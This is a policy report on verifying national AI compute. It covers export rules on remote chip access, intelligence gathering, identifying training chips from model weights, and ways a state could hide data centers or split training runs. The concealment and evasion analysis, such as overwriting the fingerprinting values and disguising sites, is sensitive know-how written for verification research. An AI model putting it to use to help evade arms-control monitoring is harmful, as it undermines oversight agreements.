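A Commerce Department rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, addresses the tenant. Suppliers need a license if they know that a data center anywhere will give companies headquartered in China, or in other restricted countries, access to more than 12 million units of total processing performance. The unit is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the length of the numbers in bits. For an H100 working on 8-bit numbers, the calculation is

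1,979 × 8 = 15,832

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 chips

At 40 percent of peak speed, 758 H100s would take about 26 years to complete a training run the size of Grok 4's, so any rental large enough to train a leading model is far above the threshold. The rule adds together data centers that share a workload, so if a company split a training run across several sites to stay below the threshold, the sites would count as one rental if anyone noticed the connection.

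The rule also creates records. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) says suppliers should obtain evidence of the data center's checks on its customers, including who directly or indirectly owns them. A refusal to provide it is a red flag that the supplier must resolve before shipping. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) says the rule also applies when someone else uses the chips to train models for a restricted company. Operators already renting above the threshold have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license. The rule also requires licenses for chips sent to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, but exempts American companies that file reports.

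Billing records would be much more informative than images. They show how many chips a customer reserved and for how long, so an observer can calculate the largest training run the customer could have done. A customer with 10,000 H100s for 90 days could perform about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP at 40 percent utilization, an eighth of a run the size of Grok 4's. The pattern of use would also help, because a customer that keeps thousands of chips busy for weeks is more likely to be training a model than one whose use rises and falls with its users' working day.

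A cloud provider may know only its direct customer, which could be a new company in Singapore renting for someone in China, as in the smuggling cases. Many providers also rent out whole machines without seeing what runs on them. Customer records belong to the provider, so the observer needs a government that can demand them. Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centers there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Officials could use those figures to check a buyer's claimed chips against its electricity use, but not to identify the tenants.

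If the host broke off an agreement, the country where its firms rented chips could still inspect the rental bills and end the rentals. That country could do neither for chips in the host's own territory.

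## Intercepted communications, cyber operations and human sources

Satellite images can show where a data center is, and customs records can suggest which chips went there. To find out who uses the chips and whether they are training a large model, an observer needs the messages, records or testimony of the people involved. States collect these by intercepting communications (signals intelligence), breaking into computer networks and recruiting people with access. Baker and colleagues propose six layers of checks, and this kind of intelligence gathering is the one they think a state might manage without the host's consent, though they call its effectiveness unclear.

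There is little public evidence because intelligence agencies keep their successes secret. No government appears to have published an intercepted message or stolen document about a rival's AI chips.

| Source | What it could add | What is public |
|---|---|---|
| Intercepted calls and messages | Purpose of a site, its customer, dates of a run | Nothing about AI chips |
| Access to suppliers' or utilities' networks | Orders, repairs, hourly electricity use | An American operation against Huawei, Chinese intrusions into American utilities |
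| Emissions sensing | Rhythm of the chips' work | Laboratory experiments |
| Insiders and defectors | Whatever the person has seen | Nuclear cases, unnamed sources on DeepSeek |
| Released models | Type of chip, rough number of chips | A study of Chinese models |

### Messages and networks

Running a large cluster takes a lot of communication. Engineers message each other when hardware fails, managers ask when the model will be ready, and the utility wants notice before a 100 MW load comes on. Suppose an observer intercepted a message saying that 20,000 H100s would be busy for ten weeks. At 40 percent of peak speed, the run could reach about 4.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 16-bit operations, a tenth of the training compute of Grok 4. In 8-bit operations the total would be twice as high.

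Intercepting that message would be difficult. Engineers at a Chinese site communicate mostly over cables that never leave China, and encryption hides what they say, though not always whom they contact. They can also avoid networks. According to AFP's *Malaysia is verifying media reports* (2025), the Wall Street Journal found that Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia in March 2025 with hard drives of data for building AI models in data centers there. Monitoring internet traffic would not have detected this, but an airline booking or a customs search could have revealed it.

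The best-documented intrusion into a company that matters for Chinese AI is Shotgiant, a US National Security Agency (NSA) operation against Huawei. The New York Times and Der Spiegel published details in March 2014 from documents that Edward Snowden had taken from the agency. The NSA had broken into servers at Huawei's headquarters in Shenzhen to learn whether the company worked with the Chinese military and how to exploit its equipment to spy on the customers who bought it. The agency obtained emails and the source code of Huawei products. The published documents did not settle whether Huawei was working for the military. Huawei objected that the United States was doing what it accused Huawei of doing.

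Huawei was then known mainly for telephone networks, and the documents contain nothing about AI chips. Similar access today could reveal how many Ascend chips the company ships and to whom, which outsiders can only estimate. Their estimates for 2025 range from 200,000 to about 800,000. The lowest is the Commerce Department's, which gives little reason to think that the American government had access to Huawei's records, though an agency with access might not tell the department. Huawei has also had time since 2014 to improve its security.

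In February 2024, American agencies said that a group working for China, which they call Volt Typhoon, had kept access to some American energy, water, transport and communications networks for at least five years. China denied involvement. The agencies thought the group was preparing for sabotage in a crisis. But an intruder with comparable access to a grid company's metering system could read a data center's hourly load, which satellites can't show.

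Badly configured servers can reveal their hardware to anyone who connects to them, so some evidence can be collected without breaking in. The Vanguard's *Study Links Six Chinese AI Models to Nvidia Blackwell Chips* mentions an earlier discovery of Nvidia B300 chips exposed on China Telecom's network. An operator who wanted to hide a cluster would keep it off the internet, so searches for exposed servers mostly find clusters whose operators were careless.

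### Emissions

Electronic equipment gives off weak electromagnetic signals that carry traces of what it is doing. In 1985 the Dutch engineer Wim van Eck showed that he could reproduce the picture on a computer screen by picking up its emissions from a distance. Researchers at Columbia University reported in 2022 that a cheap magnetic sensor on a graphics card's power cable let them work out the structure of the neural network running on the card.

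That sensor sat on the cable. The magnetic field of a small device weakens roughly with the cube of the distance:

field at distance r = field at distance r₀ × (r₀ ÷ r)³

Moving the sensor from 1 centimeter away to a fence 500 meters away would weaken the field by a factor of about 125 trillion, and thousands of other chips would mask what remained. The power swings of a whole training run should be easier to sense, but someone would still have to plant a device near the site's power lines. This remains a supposition because no test on a working AI data center appears to be public.

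### Insiders

Large models take many people to build. Baker and colleagues counted the contributors listed in three technical reports and found 287 for GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google's Gemini. The lists leave out construction and maintenance workers, and for GPT-4 the staff of Microsoft, which supplied the computers. If each of n people has the same small chance p of becoming a source, independently of the others, then

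chance of at least one source = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| People who know about the project | If p is 1 in 1,000 | If p is 1 in 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 (a small, vetted team) | 3 percent | 14 percent |
| 287 (GPT-4) | 25 percent | 76 percent |
| 529 (Llama 3) | 41 percent | 93 percent |
| 1,254 (Gemini) | 71 percent | Over 99 percent |

Both values of p are invented, and nobody has measured the real one. The formula also overstates the observer's chances, since a host that watches its engineers closely lowers p for all of them at once. But it shows why a host would keep the team small. Baker and colleagues expect keeping it small to become easier as AI systems take over engineering work, though they think some people would still have to lead the project and maintain the buildings.

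An insider can reveal what happens inside a building that others have only seen from outside. American spy planes had photographed Israel's nuclear site at Dimona by 1960. In 1986 Mordechai Vanunu, a former technician there, gave the Sunday Times photographs he had taken inside. Experts who examined them concluded that Israel could have 100 to 200 nuclear weapons, far more than most outsiders had assumed. Israeli agents abducted Vanunu, and he spent 18 years in prison.

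Scher and Thiergart are more optimistic than Baker and colleagues about whistleblower programs and interviews, which they expect to be effective, but they have a cooperating host in mind. Wasil and colleagues recommend regular meetings between inspectors and employees, because a determined state could otherwise stop its staff from making contact. Those meetings would end when the host expelled the inspectors. An observer could still offer money. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties their information leads to, and three of them shared $83 million after exposing misconduct at Merrill Lynch. But they could claim the money without leaving their country, while an engineer who sold information to a foreign government would be committing espionage.

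### Official claims about DeepSeek's chips

American officials have twice made claims about the computing power of DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI developer, that seem to rest at least partly on secret information. Reuters' *DeepSeek aids China's military and evaded export controls, US official says* (June 2025) quoted an unnamed senior State Department official. According to Asia Times, the official said DeepSeek had tried to use shell companies in Southeast Asia to get restricted H100 chips. Notebookcheck reports that the official also accused it of trying to use chips in foreign data centers remotely.

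The official also cited more than 150 appearances by DeepSeek in procurement records for the Chinese military and related institutions. These records concern DeepSeek's customers, and the official published no evidence about its chips. Three people in the industry told Reuters that DeepSeek had some H100s, but probably far fewer than the rumored 50,000. Nvidia replied that DeepSeek had lawfully acquired H800s, a version made for China, and not H100s, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI firm DeepSeek reportedly using shell companies*.

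Congressional suspicion that GPUs were being diverted to China rested on more public evidence. Tom's Hardware's *Lawmakers demand answers from Nvidia over suspected GPU diversions to China* traces it to Nvidia's financial filings, which showed a sharp rise in shipments to Singapore after the export restrictions began. The filings show that buyers in Singapore ordered a lot of chips, but not that any reached DeepSeek.

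In December 2025 the technology news site The Information, citing six unnamed sources, reported that DeepSeek was involved in smuggling Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia decries far-fetched reports of smuggling in face of DeepSeek training reports* recounts the claim that shell companies equipped data centers in Southeast Asia, let inspectors approve them, and then moved the servers to China. According to DigiTimes (2025), Nvidia said it had found no credible proof of this but would pursue any leads, and DeepSeek did not respond.

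The most specific official claim came two months later. In Reuters' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (2026), a senior Trump administration official said that DeepSeek had trained its next model on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which were probably at its data center in Inner Mongolia. The official expected DeepSeek to remove technical signs of the chips before releasing the model, and declined to say how the government knew or how DeepSeek had obtained them. Nvidia declined to comment and DeepSeek did not respond. The Chinese embassy did not address whether the chips were there, and criticized the United States for politicizing trade and technology. China's foreign ministry did not address it either, and said it was not aware of the circumstances, according to The Telegraph India's *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban*.

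*US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reported in June that a US interagency panel had approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List, but that the administration had held off to avoid friction with Beijing. In October the US government ordered its agencies to stop using DeepSeek's tools. China again objected to the overuse of national security arguments, according to Xinhua's *China slams U.S. ban on DeepSeek AI tools* (2026).

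### Why secret evidence persuades fewer people

When a government bases a claim on secret sources, its allies have to trust it, and it may have reasons to exaggerate. Within a day of the February claim, former White House officials were using it in an argument over whether to sell H200s to China. Human sources can also lie. In February 2003, US Secretary of State Colin Powell told the UN Security Council that Iraq had mobile laboratories for biological weapons. The main source was an Iraqi defector in Germany, code-named Curveball, who later admitted he had made them up.

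American officials also suspect a former executive of Megaspeed, the Singaporean chip-rental company, of working for Chinese intelligence. China calls this groundless speculation, according to The Straits Times' *US using spy claims related to Nvidia’s Jensen Huang*, and La Nouvelle Tribune's *Affaire Jensen Huang* (2026) notes that no public evidence confirms the suspicion.

Publishing the evidence would help, but it could also destroy the source. If Washington released a message between DeepSeek's engineers, DeepSeek would learn which channel was insecure and stop using it. Baker and colleagues suggest that states with weak intelligence services could rely on a stronger state to monitor its rival, since the stronger state has a strong interest in catching violations. But it also has an interest in accusing its rival, so its reassurances would be more believable than its accusations.

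Governments have sometimes used commercial satellite images to discuss intelligence publicly without exposing their own sources. In 2021, researchers at the Federation of American Scientists used such images to find more than 100 suspected missile silos under construction in western China. US Strategic Command then all but confirmed the discovery on Twitter. Good Authority argues that the command had probably long known about the silos and could now discuss them without exposing its own satellites. It may also have kept quiet to avoid pressure at home for a confrontation. In 2014, NATO published images from the American company DigitalGlobe to show Russian forces near and inside Ukraine. When Moscow disputed the dates of the images, outsiders could check them with the company.

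This approach works better for silos than for AI chips. An image of a silo field is itself evidence of the violation or the buildup. An image of a data center in Inner Mongolia would confirm that DeepSeek had a building there, but the dispute was only about the chips inside.

### What a released model reveals

Better evidence on DeepSeek's chips came from its V4 model, which it released in April 2026 with open weights, so anyone could download the numbers that make up the model. In November, Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, published an analysis of those weights and others in Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*.

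Training starts from random weights, which a program generates from a number called a seed. The same seed always produces the same sequence. PyTorch, the usual software for this, divides the work among a chip's processing units, so the number of units determines where each value lands. In a simplified example from Kasanmascheff's *DeepSeek AI Model Files Point to Training on Nvidia Blackwell Chips*, one unit fills positions 1, 49 and 97 when there are 48 units, and positions 1, 41 and 81 when there are 40. Nvidia's Hopper chips, which include the H100, have 132 units, and Blackwell chips have 148 or 152, according to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained*.

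Training overwrites most of the starting values, but some survive, such as those for symbols that never appeared in the training text. DePue searched about 6 trillion combinations of seed and layout for one that reproduced the surviving values. In a search that large, chance alone should produce a best match of about 8 standard deviations. For the six models he identified as Blackwell-based, from DeepSeek and three other Chinese companies, the strongest matches ranged from 49 to 1,385 standard deviations.

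He then ran the software on real chips. An older H100 reproduced the preserved values of DeepSeek's previous model, V3. A Blackwell B300 exactly reproduced 445 of 469 rows from V4-Flash, the smaller version of V4. Neither chip could reproduce the other model's values. The method's results also matched the developers' statements for all 24 models whose hardware they had disclosed. The report is self-published, but anyone with the weights and a rented chip can repeat the main test.

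The result supports half of the February claim. It is strong evidence that DeepSeek used Blackwells to create V4-Flash's starting values. It would be odd to use them only for that, but DePue says the result doesn't prove that the same chips did the training. The weights also don't show where the chips were, and DeepSeek could have rented them in Malaysia, which was probably legal at the time. AMD's MI300X can reproduce the Blackwell layout if the operator switches off at least half of its processing units, and DePue could rule this out completely only for V4-Flash.

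Analysts can also estimate the number of chips:

chips = 6 × active parameters × training tokens ÷ (speed per chip × utilization × duration)

Active parameters are the weights that the model uses for each token, or piece of text. DeepSeek published the figures needed to check this calculation for V3, which has 37 billion active parameters and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. These figures imply about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training compute, which would take 2.64 million chip-hours at 35 percent of an H800's 16-bit speed. DeepSeek's paper reported about 6 percent more, 2,788,000 chip-hours, as Allen noted in testimony to Congress. On DeepSeek's 2,048 chips, the reported chip-hours would have taken 57 days.

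The estimate is much rougher when the developer doesn't disclose the number of tokens, since the weights don't record it. For Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, Unemployment Labs estimates 2,000 to 3,000 Blackwells, with a range from 1,000 to 8,000. At 2.5 H100e each, 3,000 Blackwells are 7,500 H100e, which would need about 6 MW of IT power. Satellites reliably identify data centers from 10 MW, so they could miss a cluster of this size unless it is inside a larger site.

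A Hopper match is less useful to an observer looking for smuggled chips, because the H800, which Nvidia could sell to China until October 2023, leaves the same trace as the H100, which it could not sell there. The newest models that DePue could read from Alibaba, Tencent and several other Chinese developers match Hopper.

This method requires the model's weights, so it doesn't work when the owner keeps them private, even if the public can use the model through a website. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't release the weights of their leading models, so the method helps an American observer watching China more than a Chinese observer watching the United States. It is also easy to defeat now that it is public. A developer can overwrite the unused values before release, generate the starting weights on a different chip, or simply not release the model.

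### Silence, travel and hiring

A lack of publications can be a clue. In 1940 the Soviet physicists Georgy Flyorov and Konstantin Petrzhak discovered that uranium nuclei occasionally split on their own. Flyorov expected foreign scientists to respond to the discovery. In early 1942, while serving as an air force lieutenant, he searched foreign journals in a university library in Voronezh and found no response. He also found that the journals had stopped printing papers on nuclear fission and that the leading physicists in the field had stopped publishing. American scientists had agreed in 1940 to hold back such papers. Flyorov concluded that the United States was building an atomic bomb, and in April 1942 he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet program.

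Flyorov was right, but he couldn't tell from the silence where the Americans were working or how far they had got. The Soviet Union learned that from spies, including Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos. Soviet intelligence had already received reports about British bomb research in 1941, so it is uncertain how much Flyorov's letter influenced Stalin.

The strength of an inference like Flyorov's depends on how unusual the silence is:

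odds after the silence = odds before × (chance of silence with a secret program ÷ chance of silence without one)

Suppose an observer thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a laboratory has a secret program, and that a laboratory with one would stop publishing 90 percent of the time. If the laboratory stops publishing, and 10 percent of laboratories without a secret program would also stop, the probability rises to 50 percent. If 60 percent of them would also stop, it rises only to 14 percent.

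AI is now closer to the second case. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it withheld the model's size, hardware and training compute, citing competition and safety. A Chinese company that stopped publishing might have the same reasons. Silence would mean more if several laboratories that had regularly released open models all stopped in the same month, or if well-known researchers stopped publishing and their employers wouldn't say where they were.

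Travel limits are also ambiguous. In early 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. Such a broad warning suggests that Beijing considers the industry's knowledge valuable, and perhaps that it fears arrests or recruitment, but it doesn't point to a particular project the way a ban on one laboratory's staff would.

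Job advertisements can help an observer locate a data center. A data center needs electricians, cooling technicians and network engineers who live nearby, and its operator may have to advertise for them. An advertisement for technicians with experience of liquid-cooled AI servers, in a town with no known data center, would justify buying a satellite image of the town. The military could avoid advertising by transferring its own people, but their old colleagues might notice that they had gone.

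## How compute can be concealed, and what still shows

To hide AI chips from an observer, a host has to hide the building, its power supply, its heat and the people who work there. Nobody has publicly documented a large AI data center that a state deliberately concealed, so published estimates rest on physics and comparisons with other industries. Koopmanschap and Barten call active concealment under-investigated. They conclude that an observer can't rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e, though a site at the top of that range would be difficult to conceal.

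| Form of concealment | Main cost to the host | What may still show |
|---|---|---|
| Underground site | Digging, and a harder cooling problem | Excavated rock, power lines, heat at the surface |
| Converted factory | The factory's lost output | New cooling equipment, fewer deliveries of raw materials |
| Seabed site | Specialized ships and vessels, very difficult repairs | Construction and repair work |
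| Many small sites | Slower training, more buildings and staff | Each site separately, and the links between them |
| Secret run at a known site | Less capacity for other work | Nothing that outside sensors can recognize |

### Underground

A tunnel or an old mine hides computer halls from satellites, but someone has to dig the space. At the density Koopmanschap and Barten assume, 100,000 H100e would fill about 20,000 square meters. With halls 6 meters high and an equal volume for tunnels and equipment, the host would have to remove 240,000 cubic meters of rock. Rock expands by about half when broken, so this would fill 24,000 trucks carrying 15 cubic meters each, or 66 trucks a day for a year. A denser hall, like the one Global Times described in Zhengzhou, would need much less digging.

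Scher and Thiergart write that intelligence agencies already have methods for detecting underground construction, but that these may not distinguish a data center from other underground works. A mine or a road tunnel, for example, produces similar heaps of rock.

Large data centers can operate partly underground. Tencent, a Chinese technology company, has one in Guizhou province with 300,000 servers, 50,000 of them in five tunnels, according to the London School of Economics. At an assumed 500 watts per server, those in the tunnels would draw 25 MW. Tencent made no secret of the project, and a 2018 press photograph shows workers digging the tunnels.

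Heat is harder to hide than the halls. The computers in a cluster of 100,000 H100s give off about 150 MW, and rock conducts heat too slowly to absorb it. Storing a single year's heat would mean warming about 100 million cubic meters of rock by 20 degrees Celsius. If the host used air to remove the heat instead, the flow it needed would be

airflow = heat ÷ (heat capacity of air × temperature rise)

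If the cooling air warms by 15 degrees, the site needs about 8,300 cubic meters of it a second. At 10 meters a second, the exhaust would need a square opening 29 meters on each side, and the intake would need another of the same size. Cooling towers would be more practical, but they have to stand in the open air, where analysts look for them. An underground site therefore hides the computers much better than the cooling.

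Ground sensors could pick up vibrations from compressors and fans. Koopmanschap and Barten consider this especially useful for underground sites. The sensors have to be close by, so they can help confirm a suspected site but can't be used to search a whole country. The operator could also dampen the vibrations.

### Inside an existing factory

A factory that uses a lot of electricity already has the lines and transformers a data center needs. An aluminum smelter that makes 120,000 tonnes a year draws about 190 MW, roughly what 100,000 H100s need with their cooling and other overheads. Cryptocurrency miners have moved into a former smelter in Massena, New York, for its power supply. They did so openly, but they showed that the electrical part of the conversion is practical.

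An aluminum smelter converted into a data center would need a different cooling system. A smelter's pots run at about 960°C, and their waste heat rises through vents in the roof. Chips have to stay below about 100°C, so the operator would need chillers or cooling towers, which smelters don't normally have. About half of a smelter's electricity goes into making the metal and the rest becomes waste heat, so a data center drawing the same power would give off about twice as much heat. An observer with old images of the plant could look for new cooling equipment and a cooler pot-room roof.

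Deliveries would change too. A smelter of this size uses about 240,000 tonnes of alumina a year, or about eleven 60-tonne rail wagons a day. If the wagons stopped but the plant kept drawing power, the observer would have good reason to look closer. The host could avoid this by using a factory that had already closed, but then the renewed demand for power would need an explanation.

Steelworks, refineries and chemical plants are harder cases because many already have cooling towers. The observer would have to notice that a plant was making less while its towers were still heavily used. Production figures would help, but the host controls them.

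*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* ranks disguised industrial buildings as an easier way for a host to hide compute than underground or underwater sites, because equipment can arrive in ordinary shipments and staff can come and go without attracting attention. This ranking is a judgment and was not tested on real buildings. Satellites might still detect such a site after it opens, as might records of its power use if the observer could get them.

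### Under water, or beside it

A site on a shore can pump its heat into the water and do without cooling towers. A site on the seabed can also do without a visible building. Whether the warm water shows depends on how quickly it mixes:

temperature rise = heat ÷ (heat capacity of water × current speed × width of the site × mixing depth)

*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* applies this to a seabed cluster with the computing power of 100,000 H100s. If the cluster gave off 200 MW, was 100 meters wide and warmed the top 10 meters of water, a current of 0.17 meters a second would keep the temperature rise to 0.3 degrees, within the sea's natural variation. Coastal currents are usually much faster. In nearly still water, 150 MW from a site 300 meters wide would warm the surface by 0.7 degrees if the heat mixed through 35 meters of water, and by 2.4 degrees if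 it stayed in the top 10. Lakes and sheltered inlets are therefore poor hiding places.

Rivers are an intermediate case. Once fully mixed, the heat from 150 MW would warm a river flowing at 100 cubic meters a second by 0.36°C, and a river with ten times the flow by less than 0.04°C. The water near the outlet would be much warmer, because the heat would not yet have spread. Researchers once used satellite images to follow warm water for up to 100 kilometers from a South Korean nuclear plant, but that plant had a capacity of about 5,900 MW and discharged its water at the surface from a single point.

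Landsat-8, which the paper treats as the typical satellite for thermal images, has pixels 100 meters across, and clouds often block its view. SatVu's pixels are much smaller. According to the paper, its sensor probably can't measure absolute water temperatures because it records a different band of infrared light. But an observer looking for an outlet needs only the temperature contrast between neighboring patches of water, so SatVu's images may be more useful than the paper suggests.

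Repairs would be the main problem for a seabed cluster. Microsoft ran 864 servers on the seabed off Orkney, Scotland, from 2018 to 2020, and they failed at about an eighth of the rate of comparable servers on land. But together they drew only 240 kilowatts, and they included no AI chips. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, unexpected problems interrupted the run 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. If interruptions increased in proportion to the number of chips, a run on 100,000 chips would stop about every half hour. Technicians often have to reconnect or clean a part by hand. A host could install many spare connections, but the run would still take longer and cost more.

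The seabed cluster would need 75 to 100 pods of 2 MW each, and ships would probably have to visit them repeatedly. Sound could also reveal the pods, since transformers hum at twice the frequency of the power supply. By the paper's estimate, a floating sensor could hear the cluster from 5 to 20 kilometers away. But that is within the 22 kilometers of sea that a coastal state controls, and ships and wind farms make the same hum. According to the paper, seabed sites are much less likely than underground or disguised ones, and an observer would have the best chance of detecting them during construction or repairs.

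### The military complex southwest of Beijing

In *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program*, Joe Webster, a senior fellow at the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, suggests a real site where several of these methods could be combined. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that could do most intellectual work as well as people. Webster describes a military complex of about 1,500 acres, ten times the size of the Pentagon, and cites Financial Times reporting of signs of underground construction. He argues that the complex's official purpose would explain heavy security, that there is room for a large data center, and that nearby Qinglong Lake could provide cooling and partly mask the heat.

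He found no public evidence of large-scale AI computing there, but calls his check preliminary and non-specialist. ChatGPT generated the article's picture of excavators.

The case is weaker than the size of the site suggests. Webster compares its 1,500 acres with 92 acres for Meta's planned campus in Louisiana, but 92 acres is the floor area of Meta's buildings, and that site covers about 2,250 acres. The lake also probably wouldn't hide the heat. A lake loses very roughly 30 watts per square meter for each degree above its natural temperature, so a 1-square-kilometer lake absorbing 150 MW would settle about 5 degrees warmer than normal. Lakes around Beijing usually freeze in winter, so even an ordinary image could show a large patch of open water.

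Webster adds that China would try to conceal the evidence if it had such a program. That is true, but it makes a search that finds nothing weaker evidence that no program exists. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a site contains a data center, and that a check like Webster's would have an even chance of finding it. If the check finds nothing, the observer's estimate should fall to about 5 percent. If the host could hide everything, the estimate should stay at 10 percent, but then the same suspicion would apply to every large military base in the country. Scher and Thiergart warn against putting AI data centers in sensitive military facilities because it would make verification much harder.

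Webster also argues that a secret program would favor one huge campus because chips at separate sites lose time exchanging data, though this argument is weaker than it was a few years ago.

### Splitting a run over many sites

Chips have to exchange data during training because each group of chips works on different text. In the usual method, every group has its own copy of the model. After processing a batch of text, each group calculates how every number in its copy should change. The groups then average their changes before the next step, so the copies stay the same. A model with 72 billion numbers, at 4 bytes each, produces 288 gigabytes of changes per copy at every step. If a step took 10 seconds, each site would need a connection of about 230 gigabits a second, and a slow connection to one site would delay all the others.

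Companies with enough money can build such connections. Scher and Thiergart recount that Google trained its first Gemini model across several data centers, exchanging data at every step over its own network. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* quotes SemiAnalysis founder Dylan Patel as saying Microsoft had signed contracts worth more than $10 billion with fiber companies to link its data centers. Contracts and construction that large leave records an observer could find.

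Newer methods need much less traffic. In DiLoCo, each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps, then sends only the overall change in that copy. A coordinating computer averages these changes and sends back a corrected model. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a version from Google in which the sites exchange a twenty-fourth of the model at each step, so every part is updated once in 24 steps. The coordinator doesn't wait for a site that is slow or has failed. The method needed about a hundredth of the usual traffic, and models of up to 9 billion parameters did about as well on standard tests as models trained the usual way.

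A further saving comes from sending only the largest changes. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, trained a 72-billion-parameter model with volunteers connected by ordinary internet links. Each participant trained for 30 steps, then sent the largest 64 of every 4,096 changes, using 2 bits for the value and 12 for its position. The participant saved the rest and added it to the next report. The reduction per exchange is

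(4,096 ÷ 64) × (32 ÷ 14) ≈ 146

Each report was therefore about 2 gigabytes instead of 288. The sites also exchanged reports only once every 30 steps, so the total data sent fell by a factor of about 4,400 compared with sending everything at every step. A model with a trillion parameters would produce reports of about 27 gigabytes. If the sites exchanged one every ten minutes, each would upload at about 0.4 gigabits a second, which would be hard to notice in a country's ordinary internet traffic. Nobody has publicly shown that the method works for a model that large.

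The public runs are still small. The table uses the same estimate as for DeepSeek's V3, six operations per parameter per token.

| Run over the internet | Parameters | Training tokens | Approximate FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pluralis-8B | 8.6 billion | 0.5 trillion | 2.6 × 10²² |
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² |
| Psyche Consilience | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ |

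Covenant-72B, which Lidin and colleagues call the largest run of its kind, used about a thousandth of Grok 4's training compute. It scored 67.1 percent on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 65.6 percent for Meta's LLaMA-2-70B, an older model of similar size trained in a data center. It did worse on some other tests, and the two models were trained on different data, so the comparison is only rough evidence that the method works.

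For a state that owns all the chips and can lease private lines, a Google test is a closer example than volunteers with mixed equipment. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) summarizes the test, in which Google trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four American regions over links of 2 to 5 gigabits a second. The model performed as well as one trained in a single data center. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* sketches a 10-gigawatt run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometers apart. It predicts that companies, which have no need to hide, will build multi-gigawatt single sites first. A host trying to conceal its compute might accept the disadvantages of distributed training sooner.

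The efficiency lost by splitting a training run across sites depends on the equipment. The company Pluralis Research trained Pluralis-8B, described in *Agora* (2026), for 40 days on 330 machines, most with consumer graphics cards. The run processed 63 percent as much text per unit of compute as a comparable run on H100s in one place. Scher and Thiergart use a 30 percent higher cost as an illustration for 20 sites with 5,000 H100s each, and think a state could easily afford it. Splitting a run can save time when chips fail often. Douillard and colleagues simulated 1.2 million chips that each failed once a year on average. The chips spent 88 percent of their time on useful work when divided into eight groups, compared with 58 percent when they all worked together.

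### How many 10 MW sites

Satellite detection becomes unreliable for sites below about 10 MW, so a host might build many sites of about that size. How many it needs depends on the chip. This table gives the IT power for 100,000 H100e, using the figures for Horinger, Zhangbei and Nvidia's servers, and the number of sites needed at 10 MW of IT power each. The last column adds Scher and Thiergart's 30 percent.

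| Chip | IT power for 100,000 H100e | 10 MW sites | With 30 percent more compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's latest | 85 MW | 9 | 11 |
| Nvidia H100 | 145 MW | 15 | 19 |
| Ascend 910C | 210 MW | 21 | 27 |
| Ascend 950 | 365 MW | 36 | 47 |
| Nvidia H20 | 530 MW | 53 | 69 |

The Ascend 950 row is the least certain because it uses Epoch's projection for a building that hasn't opened. A host using its own Ascend chips would need more than twice as many sites as one using smuggled Blackwells, and each site would need a power connection, cooling, technicians and a network link.

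Spreading chips across more sites gives the observer more chances to find one. If it had a 10 percent chance of finding each site, independently of the others, it would have a 61 percent chance of finding at least one of 9 sites and an 89 percent chance of finding at least one of 21. But one of 21 equal sites holds less than 5 percent of the chips, and it may look like any other small data center. To recognize the site as part of a larger run, the observer would need to learn which other sites it exchanges data with. A leased line, a shared owner or identical equipment orders could reveal the connection.

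The host may not need new buildings, because it could put the chips in ordinary data centers. Scher and Thiergart cite a 2024 figure that AI accounted for less than a fifth of data centers' power use. A cluster of 5,000 H100s needs about 6 MW, which an existing cloud data center could supply if its cooling could handle the denser equipment. The observer might know about the building and still count no AI chips there. Baker and colleagues suggest checking the designs of declared data centers for hidden rooms that could hold such clusters, but that requires the host's cooperation.

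### Secret runs at known sites

A host can also hide work on AI chips that the observer has already counted. Epoch AI notes that companies may use the same data centers to experiment on, train and run AI models. The building, its power lines and its heat look much the same in each case.

How hard the chips work may not reveal whether they are training models or running finished ones. Scher and Thiergart give an example in which training uses 40 percent of the hardware's peak speed on average and running finished models uses 20 percent. A host could slow its training to 20 percent, but the run would then take twice as long or need twice as many chips, which a determined state might accept. The rhythm of training might still show up in the power supply, as *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* reports, if the observer could get a meter close enough.

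Even a reliable sign of training wouldn't reveal a secret run, because AI companies train models all the time and a secret model needs the same kinds of calculation as an ordinary one. The data that chips exchange during training stays on the site's internal network, so intercepting outside traffic would reveal little.

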